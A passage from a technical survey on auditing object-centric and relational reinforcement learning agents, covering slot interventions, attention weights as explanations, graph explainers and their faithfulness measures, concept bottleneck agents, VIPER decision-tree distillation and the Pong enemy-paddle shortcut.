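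Swaps harm the agent too. *SlotVLA* (2025) reports that one version of its robot policy succeeded in 77% of attempts with stable slot identities and 38% without them. In *DynaSlots*, carrying slots over from frame to frame improved performance by about 12 percentage points, far more than any other component tested. Swaps also invalidate an auditor's records without warning. A note that slot 2 is the coin may stop being true halfway through a level, and an edit meant for the coin will then change the door instead.

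### Numbers without names

Even a slot that holds exactly one object is a list of unlabelled numbers. The coin's column is a single entry in the 12-number description of the grid, but in a slot it may be spread over dozens of entries that also encode colour and shape. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) solves this for an image classifier by training small networks on labelled objects to read colour, shape and size from each slot. Someone must choose the attributes and supply the labels, and the networks can only report the attributes that were chosen.

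In *3D-Aware Disentangled Representation for Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Mun, Lee and colleagues (2026) split each object's slot vector into blocks and update each block separately through its own small memory of prototypes, which encourages it to specialise. They then identify what each block represents by clustering its values or swapping it between objects. On simple rendered shapes, their method scored 0.87 on a measure of how cleanly the attributes separate, compared with 0.14 for an earlier slot method. In scenes with a robot arm, the scores were 0.66 and 0.40, so an auditor who edits the "colour" block there is likely to change other attributes as well.

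### Deleting, swapping and decoding

A mask shows which parts of the image a slot draws on, but not what the slot's vector encodes or whether the policy uses it. Locatello and colleagues recommend looking at masks to check for unwanted specialisation, but say that more work is needed on whether attention explains a network's predictions. Three interventions or readouts can show more than a mask does.

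To decode a slot, an auditor runs it alone through the decoder and looks at the resulting picture. If slot A comes out as a coin with a sliver of door, it contains information about both objects. The picture may leave out a faint cue that the policy uses, because the decoder was trained to reduce pixel error. Some extractors, such as DINOSAUR, reconstruct the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels, so they don't produce a picture.

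To test whether the policy uses the coin's slot, the auditor replaces that slot alone and measures D, the change in the action probabilities. A spare empty slot from the same scene is a better replacement than a vector of zeros, because the policy was trained on scenes with empty slots, while a vector of zeros would be as unlike its training inputs as a grey patch on the screen. If D is 0, the policy may be ignoring the coin, or it may be getting the same information from another slot. The auditor can distinguish the two by removing the coin from the game itself. If that changes the action probabilities when replacing the slot did not, information about the coin is reaching the policy by another route.

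An auditor can test which attribute a policy relies on by swapping that attribute between two slots, for example by exchanging the coin's position with the door's. Swapping the whole slots would not change the output of a policy that ignores slot order. The auditor can swap positions alone only if some part of each slot's vector encodes position and little else.

Researchers have applied parts of this programme to several robot and game-playing systems, though usually not the part an auditor would most want to see. Mun and colleagues swap blocks between objects in their reinforcement learning agent's encoder and demonstrate the result with rendered images. The images show that the encoder and decoder treat colour or position as a separable attribute, but not that the robot arm would reach for a different place. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) trains a linear readout on each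 slot to find the ones that carry information about actions, but doesn't alter any slots.

The clearest tests of deleting slots come from systems whose slots don't hold objects. *SCULPT-VLA* (2026) describes a robot policy with separate groups of slots for the current subtask, motion and spatial layout. On a real fruit-collecting task, just before the policy chose an action, the experimenters replaced the slots' values with their averages from training. When they replaced all three groups, success was low, even though the policy still had direct access to image features. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) tests a team of agents with 11 concept slots in a battle game. The slots stand for things such as an individual enemy or the last action. Forcing a slot permanently on or off lowered the win rate from 100%, by an amount that depended on the slot. Each setting ran for only ten games, so one or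 two losses mean little. The slots' names also come from a post hoc attribution, so the test is stronger evidence that a slot matters than of what it means.

Nath and colleagues give each slot its own general value function, which is an expected return that sums some other signal in place of the reward. One network divides the image into five slots and computes a signal c_k from each. A second network learns to predict the five totals V₁ to V₅ and uses these predictions as inputs when it estimates the Q-values. In a grid world where the agent collects coloured objects, heat maps show that the prediction linked to the red object is high when the agent is near that object, and the same holds for the blue one. An auditor could read such a prediction as a rough measure of how close the agent is to an object, which is much more informative than a mask.

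The heat maps are evidence of what the predictions track, but they don't show whether the agent acts on any particular prediction, and the design makes that harder to determine. The slots only set the training targets. When the agent acts, the second network computes the predictions from its own image features, so deleting a slot at that moment would change nothing. The auditor would have to alter V for the red object instead. The image features also go directly into the Q-values alongside the five predictions, so the agent could find the red object without using that prediction. Agents trained with the predictions as inputs learned better than agents without them, which suggests that the predictions are useful as a group.

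Vakhitov and colleagues' agent, COMET, learns a score between 0 and 1 for each slot. The score scales the slot's influence on the policy, so it directly indicates how much the policy uses that slot. They caution that the scores are relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects. Care is needed because the slots exchange information before the scores apply. A coin with a score of 0 could still influence the action through information about it in the door's vector.

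Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) give some idea of how common such displacement may be in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. They connected slot extractors to language models that answer questions about photographs. Their best extractor, paired with the larger language model, answered 71% of questions correctly. Weighting each correct answer by the overlap between the slots' masks and the relevant objects lowered the score to 41%, and counting only the slots that most influenced the answer lowered it to 16%. Correct answers often seemed to draw on slots that lay mostly outside the relevant objects. The size of the gap is uncertain, because influence was measured with a gradient, which has the same weaknesses as saliency maps, and another attribution method gave even lower scores. An agent trained on reward might also use its slots differently from these question-answering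 models.

### Have segmentation models made slots unnecessary?

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmentation models, rather than slot methods, have largely solved the problem of separating objects. Segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) learn to outline objects from large collections of images with marked outlines. On synthetic scenes containing 11 to 23 scanned objects, SAM's masks had an average best overlap of 69.7% with the true objects. HQES, a segmentation model trained on far fewer images, reached 63.8%, and the best slot method reached 29.9%. Only the slot method had trained on scenes of this kind. Rubinstein and colleagues would like researchers to spend less effort on separating objects and more on how the separation can be used.

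One version of Rubinstein and colleagues' proposal blanks out everything except a single object, crops the image and encodes what is left. This also helps with auditing, though they don't emphasise it, because the coin's vector cannot contain the colour of the door. In slot attention, the softmax gives every slot at least a small share of every feature. Rubinstein and colleagues concede that choosing the relevant object among many masks remains difficult. One of their two selection rules uses the correct answer, which an agent would not have, to measure how well the method could do with perfect selection.

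Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis but disagrees about what to do next. Singh and colleagues confirm that how well an extractor finds objects is a poor guide to how useful it is. Among four extractors, the one with the best masks gave the worst answers on a general test. They still see a future for slots, because seven slot vectors came fairly close to 196 ordinary image vectors on several tests, though they did worse on questions about how objects and attributes combine. Vakhitov and colleagues object that supervised segmentation needs annotated data, so they keep to slot extractors that learn without it. Their extractor trains on images from random play and then stays frozen, so any object that random play never reaches will be new to it. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* instead assumes that good masks are available, so that it can study the representations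 separately. *Beyond the Encoder* (2026) looks for object representations inside the segmentation models themselves.

In one robot policy, better object masks improved robustness only when each object also had a fixed identity code. *OA-WAM* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name the objects in a scene and SAM 3 to outline and track them, so every slot comes with a description such as "red mug". In tests that changed the camera angle, the layout and the robot's starting position, the policy with slots and ordinary attention succeeded in 78.6% of trials, slightly below the 79.7% of a policy with no slots. Success rose to 89.3% when the policy could use the identity code to find an object, whatever its current position or appearance. An auditor would know which object each slot refers to, but 256 of the slot's 320 numbers are still an unnamed description of the object's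 current state. The policy can also read the image directly, so deleting the red mug's slot would not necessarily hide the mug from it.

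## What attention weights and graph edges reveal about a decision

An object extractor gives the policy a list of objects, but many decisions depend on how those objects relate, such as whether a key fits a lock. A relational architecture computes these relations and, in doing so, produces attention weights between entities or messages along the edges of a graph. An auditor can read these numbers directly from the running agent, and they look like explanations, but the auditor needs experiments to find out whether they reflect what drives the action.

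### Self-attention as message passing

Self-attention uses the same kind of matching as slot attention, but between the entities themselves, such as the walker, the coin and the door. Learned linear maps turn entity i's vector eᵢ into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and entity i draws on entity j with the weight w_ij:

w_ij = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ_l exp(qᵢ · k_l / √d)

aᵢ = Σⱼ w_ij vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. Entity i's weights add up to 1, so entities don't compete for inputs as slots do. A small network f then updates the entity, eᵢ′ = eᵢ + f(aᵢ). Most designs run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own three maps, and pass all their results to f.

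A graph network does much the same along the edges of a graph. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give a general formula for one round of message passing. When a node adds up its incoming messages, the formula is:

hᵢ′ = φ(hᵢ, Σ_{j∈N(i)} c_ij ψ(hⱼ, hᵢ))

N(i) is the set of nodes with an edge to node i. The function ψ computes a message, the coefficient c_ij scales it, and φ updates the node. The two sets of equations correspond term by term:

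| Message passing | Self-attention |
|---|---|
| Node state hᵢ | Entity vector eᵢ |
| Neighbours N(i) | All entities, including i itself |
| Message ψ(hⱼ, hᵢ) | Value vⱼ |
| Coefficient c_ij | Attention weight w_ij |
| Update φ | eᵢ + f(aᵢ) |

If a designer leaves out the edge between two nodes in a graph, an auditor can rule out any direct message between them. Self-attention gives no such guarantee, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every entity sends at least a weak message to every other. A missing edge blocks only the direct route, though. After two rounds of message passing, information from the door can reach the walker through the coin.

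The weights describe the averaging exactly, but they don't measure how much each entity contributes. Suppose the walker gives the coin a weight of 0.7, the door 0.2 and itself 0.1, and that their values are the single numbers 0, 4 and 1 respectively. The result is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. A picture of the weights would show the walker attending mainly to the coin, but the coin adds nothing to the sum and the door supplies 0.8 of the 0.9.

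### Keys and locks in Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World, a game with simple visuals that requires difficult planning. In a room of 12 × 12 pixels, a loose key is one coloured pixel and a box is two adjacent pixels. The right pixel of a box is the lock, whose colour shows which key opens it, and the left pixel is the content. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the gem that the agent has to collect. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box ends the level.

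The relational agent trained on levels with at most four boxes on the way to the gem. The control agent had convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks.

| Levels | Relational agent solved | Control agent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes in sequence | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes in sequence | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock colours in a new pairing | 97% | 13% |

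The "new" pairings had appeared in training, but only on paths that led away from the gem.

Zambaldi and colleagues drew the agent's attention weights as arrows between objects. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and in another, mostly to the agent's own pixel, which might help with navigation. Keys and their locks have the same colour, so the link could have been simple colour matching. The researchers repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes instead of colours, and keys still attended to the right locks.

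These pictures fit the agent's behaviour well, but nobody altered an attention weight in the trained agent to see whether it would choose a different lock. The control agent lacks the whole relational module and was trained separately, so the comparison shows that the design helps but doesn't show that this particular head guides the agent. The 97% result on new pairings is better evidence that the agent learned a general matching rule, but that rule could be in a different head or in the layers after the attention.

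The entities are also cells of the processed image rather than objects, so they include cells of bare floor. After two convolutional layers with 2 × 2 filters, each cell combines a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. A 12 × 12 image gives at least 100 cells, so one head computes at least 10,000 weights per step. Zambaldi and colleagues chose to display the few that connect relevant objects. *Relational-Grid-World* (2020) shows a heat map from another Box-World agent whose attention also fell on empty cells around the key and the agent. The paper attributes this to filters wider than one cell and predicts that it will disappear with more training. But a floor cell beside a key does contain the key's colour, so training puts little pressure on an agent to stop using it.

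An agent may not need informative attention weights. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes replacing self-attention with an unweighted sum in two graph-network agents. They learned more slowly at first but performed about as well by the end of training. Such an agent weights all messages equally and selects what matters within the messages themselves, so a plot of the weights would not show that selection.

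### Four heads between the screen and the action

In Box-World, attention is one stage among several. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made it a bottleneck that everything the agent sees must pass through. Their agent for Atari games first turns the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 = 540 cells, each with a key K_c and a value V_c. A memory network, the LSTM, sends out four queries, one per head, based on its state at the previous step. Each head then computes one weighted average over the whole grid:

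A_c = exp(q · K_c) / Σ_c′ exp(q · K_c′)

answer = Σ_c A_c V_c

The grid's values contain 540 × 120 = 64,800 numbers. Each head returns only 184, of which 64 encode position, so the four heads together return 736. The LSTM chooses the action from these 736 numbers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward.

The bottleneck did not reduce the typical score. Over 57 games, the attention agent's median human-normalised score (0% for random play, 100% for a reference human) was 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for a feedforward network without the bottleneck and 45.0% for a baseline with an LSTM. Results varied widely between games. The attention agent scored 1,138.9% in Amidar, where the feedforward network scored 50.9%, but only 12.3% in Chopper Command, where the feedforward network scored 5,885.2%.

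Attention maps from this agent tend to highlight the player, the enemies and the score. Part of each query matches content and part matches position, so Mott and colleagues could also separate the two. In the racing game Enduro, one head mostly followed a place just ahead of the player's car, whatever was there. They call such spots "tripwires". In Space Invaders, for example, a head attends to a point near the player's ship, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses it.

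Mott and colleagues wanted to show that attention influences the agent's actions and doesn't merely accompany them. They pasted an extra enemy fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The experiment intervened on the image, not on the attention. Adding the fish changed both the attention and the action, but this would also happen if the attention were a by-product with no effect on the action. A test of whether the attention matters would leave the fish in the image, set the attention on it to zero, and check whether the agent still fires. Mott and colleagues also didn't add the fish for the feedforward network, which might have fired at it just as quickly.

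In a different experiment, they did alter the weights. In four games, they set every weight below a tenth of the head's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the agent play on. Scores stayed broadly the same. This is good evidence that the agent can do without the dark regions of its maps, which is more than the Box-World pictures show. It doesn't show which of the bright regions a given action depends on, because we can learn little about one move from an average score over whole games.

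### What an attended cell contains

Even if a bright cell in the attention map is essential, its content may come from elsewhere on the screen. In Mott's agent, the first convolutional layer has 8 × 8 filters that move 4 pixels at a time, and the second has 4 × 4 filters that move 2 positions at a time. Each cell therefore covers a square 20 pixels wide (8 + 3 × 4), but neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart, so their squares overlap by 12 pixels.

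The next layer, a convolutional LSTM, spreads information further. At every step it combines each cell with its eight neighbours and with what those neighbours stored at the previous step. Information can move one cell in any direction per step, so it can cross the height of the grid in 26 steps, or about 100 frames of play, since the agent sees one frame in four. By then, a cell that shows a fish can contain something about the oxygen gauge at the other end of the screen. The architecture allows this but doesn't guarantee it, and the attention map looks the same either way. The cutoff experiment would not detect it either, because removing a cell doesn't remove the information that other cells have picked up from it.

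Stacked attention blocks have the same effect in a single step. After one block in Box-World, every entity's vector includes a weighted mixture of all the others. In the second block, a strong weight on a lock may pass on information about the gem, so starting with clean object vectors helps only in the first block.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a language model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the main experiments. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes caused complete failure. The review concludes that researchers need to remove heads and observe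 the effect, because looking at weights is not enough.

The walker's sum illustrates the first of these findings and its limits. Weights of 0.1 for the coin, 0 for the door and 0.9 for the walker also produce a sum of 0.9. The output therefore doesn't determine the weights, and a correct output doesn't justify a particular reading of them. But the door is still relevant, because the network used the original weights, and with those weights, removing the door's message would lower the sum from 0.9 to 0.1.

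Work from October 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether attention reveals what drives a decision. *STAR* (2026) describes steering a robot policy by changing its hidden states (the network's internal activations). With and without the change, the attention maps in late layers looked much the same, as did the share of attention on the object the robot was handling. An auditor who watched only the maps would have missed the intervention. *VAttnPO* (2026), however, reports that the effect of masking tokens (the units of text or image that such models process) on behaviour depended on how highly the tokens ranked in attention. The paper still says that attention is not a causal explanation.

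These results are compatible. Attention can be a useful guide on average over many tokens and still mislead about a single decision, which is what an auditor usually needs to explain. A particular reading needs its own test. Take the claim that a Box-World agent with the red key walks to the red lock because one head links the two:

| Intervention | Prediction if the claim is right | What the result can't show alone |
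|---|---|---|
| Change the lock's colour in the game | The agent stops heading for it | Whether the attention head carries the information |
| Set the weight from key to lock to 0 | The agent hesitates or goes elsewhere | If nothing changes, whether another head has taken over |
| Move that weight to a different lock | The agent heads for the other lock | Which property of the lock matters |
| Keep the weight but swap in the value vector of a blue lock | The agent stops treating the lock as red | Whether the colour came from this cell originally |
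| Set the weight on an unrelated cell to 0 | Nothing changes | Whether the head matters; this is the control |

Moving the weight is the most informative of these, because sending the agent to a chosen lock requires the head to work as claimed, whereas almost any damage to a network can stop it from doing something.

An auditor can remove an entity's weight in two ways, and the results can differ. In the walker example, the coin has a weight of 0.7. If the auditor blocks the coin's message and leaves the other weights alone, the sum stays at 0.9 because the coin's value was 0, so the coin appears irrelevant. If the auditor instead deletes the edge and lets the softmax redistribute the weights, the door gets 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67, the walker gets 0.33, and the sum rises to 3.0. The coin matters a great deal by this second method because its high weight was keeping the door's weight low.

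To measure how much this choice matters, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked the edges of graphs by importance in two ways, by deleting edges and by blocking messages, and scored each ranking with both methods. In networks that only add up the messages, the two methods gave identical results, as the mathematics predicts. In 10 of 11 usable combinations of dataset and network with adjustable coefficients, how the two rankings compared depended on the scoring method. In nine of those 10, each ranking scored higher under the method used to build it. They don't call either method correct, and recommend reporting which one was used and trying both when the question doesn't determine which to use. Their networks classify whole graphs, but the same ambiguity exists in any policy that normalises its attention.

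### Selecting a small subgraph

A graph policy has too many edges to read one by one, so researchers use a second program, an explainer, to pick out a few. *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies one to a robot arm that stacks blocks. Each block and each target position (goal) is a node, and every node has an edge to every other. A node carries five numbers: its type (block or goal), its three coordinates, and whether the goal is filled or the block is in place. The policy selects a block and a goal, and a ready-made routine moves the block there.

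With three blocks and three goals the graph has 15 edges, and there are 455 ways to keep three of them. With nine of each there are 153 edges and 585,276 ways. Lin and colleagues modified a standard tool, GNNExplainer, which searches by gradient instead of trying every combination. It attaches an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to each edge, uses it to scale the messages along that edge, and runs the policy. It then adjusts these numbers so that the output stays close to the original while as few edges as possible remain. A similar mask F covers the five node features. Formally, the explainer looks for the edges G_S and the mask F that minimise the remaining uncertainty about the policy's choice Y:

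min H(Y | π(G_S, x ⊙ F)), with |E_S| ≤ c_E and Σ F ≤ c_F

H is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty), x is the table of node features, and c_E and c_F limit the number of edges and features. The result is a statement such as "the policy chose this block because of its relation to these three nodes, and the most important feature was height".

The explanations helped to diagnose weak policies. Lin and colleagues trained their main policy to imitate 20 expert demonstrations and compared it with two policies of the same kind trained by reinforcement learning. Over 100 decisions in a five-block task, the better reinforcement learning policy relied almost entirely on height, while the imitation policy also used the feature that shows whether a goal is filled. The imitation policy filled 85% to 100% of the goals with nine blocks, depending on the type of graph network, whereas the reinforcement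 learning policy filled only 67% with three. The gated network relied on coordinates alone, even after training on 15,000 demonstrations. Relying on coordinates works for a single stack but not for several side by side, and in a test with three stacks the gated network filled 60% of the goals, against nearly 100% for two other types.

In Lin and colleagues' real-robot test, the camera sometimes misreported whether a goal was filled. The policy then picked the wrong goal, so only 80% of its choices were correct when it packed a box. These errors are as expected if the policy depends on the "filled" feature, but the researchers did not flip that feature in a controlled test to see whether the choice would change. The positions came from markers on the blocks, so the study also doesn't test what happens when an extractor has to find the objects.

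Although the policy has a relational architecture, the explanation is post hoc. The explainer runs after training and solves its own optimisation problem, and a different explainer can select different edges from the same policy. The architecture supplies the candidate edges. Object saliency on a flat network removes objects that the network may not represent, whereas a graph explainer scales messages that the policy computes. A faithful explanation is therefore easier to find with a relational policy, but not guaranteed.

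### Explaining a team of agents

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tested three explainers on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each policy had one graph attention layer, with agents as nodes and communication channels as edges. Teams of three, four or five simulated robots had to reach separate goals without colliding, pass through a narrow gap, or find a hidden landmark. The robots couldn't sense each other, so they depended on messages.

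GraphMask keeps or drops each edge entirely, GNNExplainer gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, and AttentionExplainer simply reports the policy's attention weights. Kailas and colleagues scored the resulting subgraph G_S with four measures, where F(G) is the policy's output on the full graph:

Fid₊ = |F(G) − F(G∖G_S)|

Fid₋ = |F(G) − F(G_S)|

Fid_Δ = Fid₊ − Fid₋

Unf = 1 − exp(−KL(F(G) ‖ F(G_S)))

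Removing the edges that matter should change the output, giving a large Fid₊, and keeping only those edges should reproduce it, giving a small Fid₋. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the unfaithfulness score Unf is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they diverge.

Over 50 runs per setting, GNNExplainer tended to have the highest Fid_Δ, followed by AttentionExplainer and then GraphMask. GraphMask was also the worst on unfaithfulness, while AttentionExplainer was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size and slightly worse in the other four. Reading off the attention weights therefore did about as well as GNNExplainer's dedicated search on unfaithfulness, but tended to do worse on Fid_Δ.

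Kailas and colleagues then changed how they trained the policies. They added a penalty for spread-out attention to the usual training loss:

loss = loss_PPO + λ H(α), where H(α) = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, α stands for the attention weights, and λ was 10 or 50 depending on the task. For three agents, equal weights have an entropy H of 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. The penalty therefore pushes each robot to concentrate its attention weights on fewer others. With the penalty, AttentionExplainer became the best of the three explainers on all tasks, while GNNExplainer's results were mixed and GraphMask's Fid_Δ didn't improve.

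Part of this gain may be mechanical, because AttentionExplainer uses the attention weights themselves as its subgraph. If each of five robots gives equal weight to all five, the explanation keeps 20% of every edge and its complement keeps 80%, so removing the explanation changes little. Removing it changes much more when the weights are concentrated, whether or not the policy has become easier to understand. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Kailas and colleagues show that the distance between the subgraph and its complement, Σ |2α − 1|, is smallest when the weights are equal. But for three agents, the distance is 1 both for equal weights and for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It grows only once a single weight exceeds one half, so lower entropy doesn't always increase the separation.

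The penalty had little effect on performance overall, with some exceptions. In the narrow-gap task with four robots, for example, the success rate rose from 69% to 100% while the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1. Because the penalty produces a different policy, it can help a developer who is willing to retrain, but it doesn't explain a policy that is already in use. AttentionExplainer's lead also shrank when the policies controlled larger teams than they were trained on, which is the kind of unfamiliar situation where an auditor most needs a reliable explanation.

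### Graph networks that explain themselves

Some graph networks build the explanation into the model. An extractor e selects a subgraph, and a classifier g receives only that subgraph:

f(G) = g(e(G))

Evidence from networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, suggests that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness, even though g can't use what it doesn't receive. None of that evidence comes from agents.

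*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several such designs with random subgraphs of the same size. On a dataset of molecules, one network's explanations had an unfaithfulness score of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for random subgraphs. On an artificial dataset, the same design classified every graph correctly, but its explanations scored 0.50, worse than the 0.42 for random subgraphs. Removing the subgraph given as the explanation affected the correctness of only 1% of predictions, while removing a random one affected 50%. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two networks that learn typical patterns for each class, and found that masking the supposedly important patterns did not change the predictions in the way a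 faithful explanation would require.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows how a network can be right when its explanation is irrelevant. In a simple example, the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Each graph also contains exactly one green and one violet node, which are useless for the task. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node as the explanation if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers "yes" to violet and "no" to green. The extractor has therefore made the decision itself and passed it to the classifier through its choice of node. The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

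Azzolin and colleagues trained real networks to do this, in most cases with little or no loss of accuracy, and found that such codes can also arise without deliberate training. Standard faithfulness measures often failed to detect them. On a molecule dataset, a measure that removes the explanation rejected only about 5% of these known bad explanations. A measure that swaps the rest of the graph for part of another graph rejected 99% on the molecules, but at most 3% in the red and blue task. Azzolin and colleagues' own measure, which combines many kinds of changes to the rest of the graph, rejected at least 94% on the molecules and on images of digits, but only about half in the red and blue task.

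An agent with an attention bottleneck could in principle use a similar code. In Mott's design, the convolutional layers could detect which side an enemy is on and direct a head to an empty spot at the top of the screen for one side or the bottom for the other. Each answer includes the position of the attended cells, so the LSTM could get the enemy's side from that position. On a map, this would be hard to distinguish from a tripwire, which is also a bright spot on an empty part of the screen. An auditor could tell them apart by moving the enemy while holding the content of the attended cells fixed and letting only the position of the attention change. If the agent still dodges to the correct side, it is responding to the position of the attention rather than to the content of those cells.

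## Concept bottleneck agents and the Pong shortcut

A Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot, computes relations with formulas that a person wrote in advance, rather than learning them as unnamed weights. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues introduced the design for Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). While reading one agent's decisions, they found a shortcut in Pong that agents trained on pixels also used.

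### Objects, written relations and a decision tree

The policy has three stages:

screen → Ω → Γ → action

Ω is the list of objects, with each object's class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. Γ is a list of relational concepts, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of a single object. Fixed functions with no learned weights compute Γ from Ω, and a user can add or delete these functions. Γ can also include properties copied directly from Ω. The last stage receives only Γ, which makes Γ a concept bottleneck.

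Suppose that in Pong the agent's paddle is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the enemy's paddle 118 and the ball 120. The vertical distances are then 20 pixels between agent and ball, 18 between agent and enemy, and 2 between enemy and ball. An auditor knows what each number means without probing the network.

Delfosse and colleagues first train a small network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from these concepts. They then distil it into a decision tree, because neural networks are easy to train with reinforcement learning but hard to read. In the game Skiing, for example, one path through the tree ends in "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

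### How VIPER builds the tree

The distillation method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed to make policies easier to check mathematically. The obvious way to copy a network is to record it playing and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. VIPER adds those examples in rounds:

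1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state with the network's choice.
2. VIPER fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree plays, and the network labels every state that the tree reaches with the action it would have taken.
4. VIPER adds these labels to the records and fits a new tree. After many rounds (80 for Pong), it keeps the tree that does best on validation.

An older algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way. VIPER's addition is to weight each state by how much a mistake there could cost:

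w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s under its own policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. If the ball is far away and the two actions have Q-values of 5.0 and 4.9, the weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the Q-values are 5.0 and −1.0, the weight is 6.0. VIPER resamples its records in proportion to these weights, so it picks the second state 60 times as often, and a small tree's few branches go to the states where the choice of action matters most.

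On Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAGGER needed 7,967. A VIPER tree of only 127 nodes scored 20, so gaining the last point took a tree about six times larger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Size affects what an auditor can do with a tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves (low simulatability).

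The weighting works less well for a SCoBot. Its network learns with PPO, which produces action probabilities but no Q-values. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues use log π(a|s) in place of Q(s, a). If two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their logarithms differ by 2.2, and if both are 0.5, the logarithms are equal. The weight then measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

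### When the tree is only a description

When the tree itself chooses the agent's actions, it is the policy, so its path from concepts to action is a faithful explanation by construction. The tree is only a post hoc explanation if the network still chooses the actions and people use the tree to interpret the network.

Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the enemy, into a tree of 31 nodes. Both had perfect scores, but an automatic solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree made the paddle oscillate and could miss. The network did not fail in this case, so an auditor who used the tree to describe it would have wrongly reported a fault. The tree was still easy to repair for use as a policy. The researchers added one node at the top, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree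 never loses the toy game.

A tree can also hide a fault in the network it copies. The 769-node tree for Atari Pong received only the ball's position and velocity and the movements of its own paddle, while the network received the whole screen, including the enemy paddle. An auditor reading the tree would conclude that the network follows the ball. Bastani and colleagues did not test whether their network depended on the enemy paddle. Later networks of the same type did depend on it, and a tree without the enemy paddle among its inputs cannot show that dependence.

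A copy can match a model's choices by using a different, correlated cue, as in Rudin's re-arrest example. Shortcuts are especially easy to miss this way because, throughout training, following them leads to the same choices as pursuing the real goal.

### Auditing Pong

The SCoBot trained on the full list of Pong objects produced a strange tree that based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. In the example above, it would use the 18 rather than the 20.

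The strategy works because the game makes the enemy follow the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the enemy moves down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. By a rough calculation, predicting the ball's height from the enemy's would leave a typical error of about 4 pixels, a quarter of the paddle's 16-pixel height, if the ball's height were spread evenly over a playing area of about 156 pixels. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the enemy may be the more dependable cue.

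Saliency maps had not revealed this shortcut. For pixel agents trained with PPO and DQN, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent tracked the ball and aimed past the opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they couldn't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the enemy invisible while it kept playing. Both the pixel agents and the SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

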